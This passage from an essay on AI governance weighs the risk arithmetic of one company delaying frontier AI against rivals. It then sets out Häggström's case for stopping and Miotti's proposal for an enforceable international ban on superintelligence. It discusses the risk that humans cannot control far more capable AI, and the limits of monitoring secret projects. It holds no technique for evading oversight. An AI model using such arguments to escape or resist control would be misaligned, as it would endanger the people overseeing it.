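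The danger from competitors is more awkward, because a delay can increase the total risk. Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of reaching a dangerous level of AI first, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it does. A careless rival would have a 20% chance of causing one. The overall risk is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

Now the careful company delays and cuts its own risk to 4%, but its chance of being first falls to 70%. The overall risk becomes

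0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.8%.

If both companies delay and each cuts its risk by one percentage point, the order stays the same and the overall risk falls to 7%. So a delay by one company can do harm even when the same delay by every company would help.

How far this applies depends on the size of the lead. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. An American law could bind the American rivals without using up much of the lead over Chinese companies. OpenAI also says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether its rivals were following comparable standards. Leading companies have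 a commercial interest in rules that bind their competitors too, but that doesn't change the arithmetic.

### The case for stopping

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that slowing down isn't nearly enough. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver needs to stop. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait he changed the figure to 85. With six more generations of self-improving models, a number he uses for illustration, the waits would add only 84 days.

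Developers can safely keep building more capable AI if warning signs appear early enough for them to stop. If there are no warning signs, slowing down only delays the disaster. Häggström's conclusion therefore depends on how much developers can learn from weaker models. Nobody has measured this well, and that uncertainty is itself a reason to develop AI very slowly.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 for an international ban on superintelligence. He sees no technical way for people to control AI much more intelligent than they are. Even if one scientist found a solution, another company or country could build superintelligence without it, so no single developer's safety case could protect everyone.

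He also thinks countries could enforce a ban. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and designs mostly from Nvidia. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and satellites can see them. The Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available images. Countries in the agreement could use export controls and sanctions to put pressure on anyone outside it.

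A ban on superintelligence would leave existing AI in use, so it would lose fewer benefits than a halt to all development. It would also avoid the race problem if every capable country took part. Amodei calls stopping infeasible and undesirable, but his worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that those states don't join. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included everybody.

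But satellite images of a data centre don't show what people are training inside it, so inspectors would need access to the computers. They would also need a definition of superintelligence that they could apply before anyone had built it, and Amodei's thresholds require a similar definition. Miotti draws encouragement from nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. But the number of countries that have them has risen from one to nine since then. If a single superintelligence could cause an irrecoverable failure, a treaty that was no better at preventing construction would not be good enough.

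Miotti himself expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to make monitoring much harder, perhaps impossible within a few years. That is a good reason to act soon if a ban is the right policy, but it also means a ban might not last. Countries would have to use the time it gave them to find better ways of controlling AI or detecting secret projects, and researchers would have to do most of that work on systems weaker than the banned ones.
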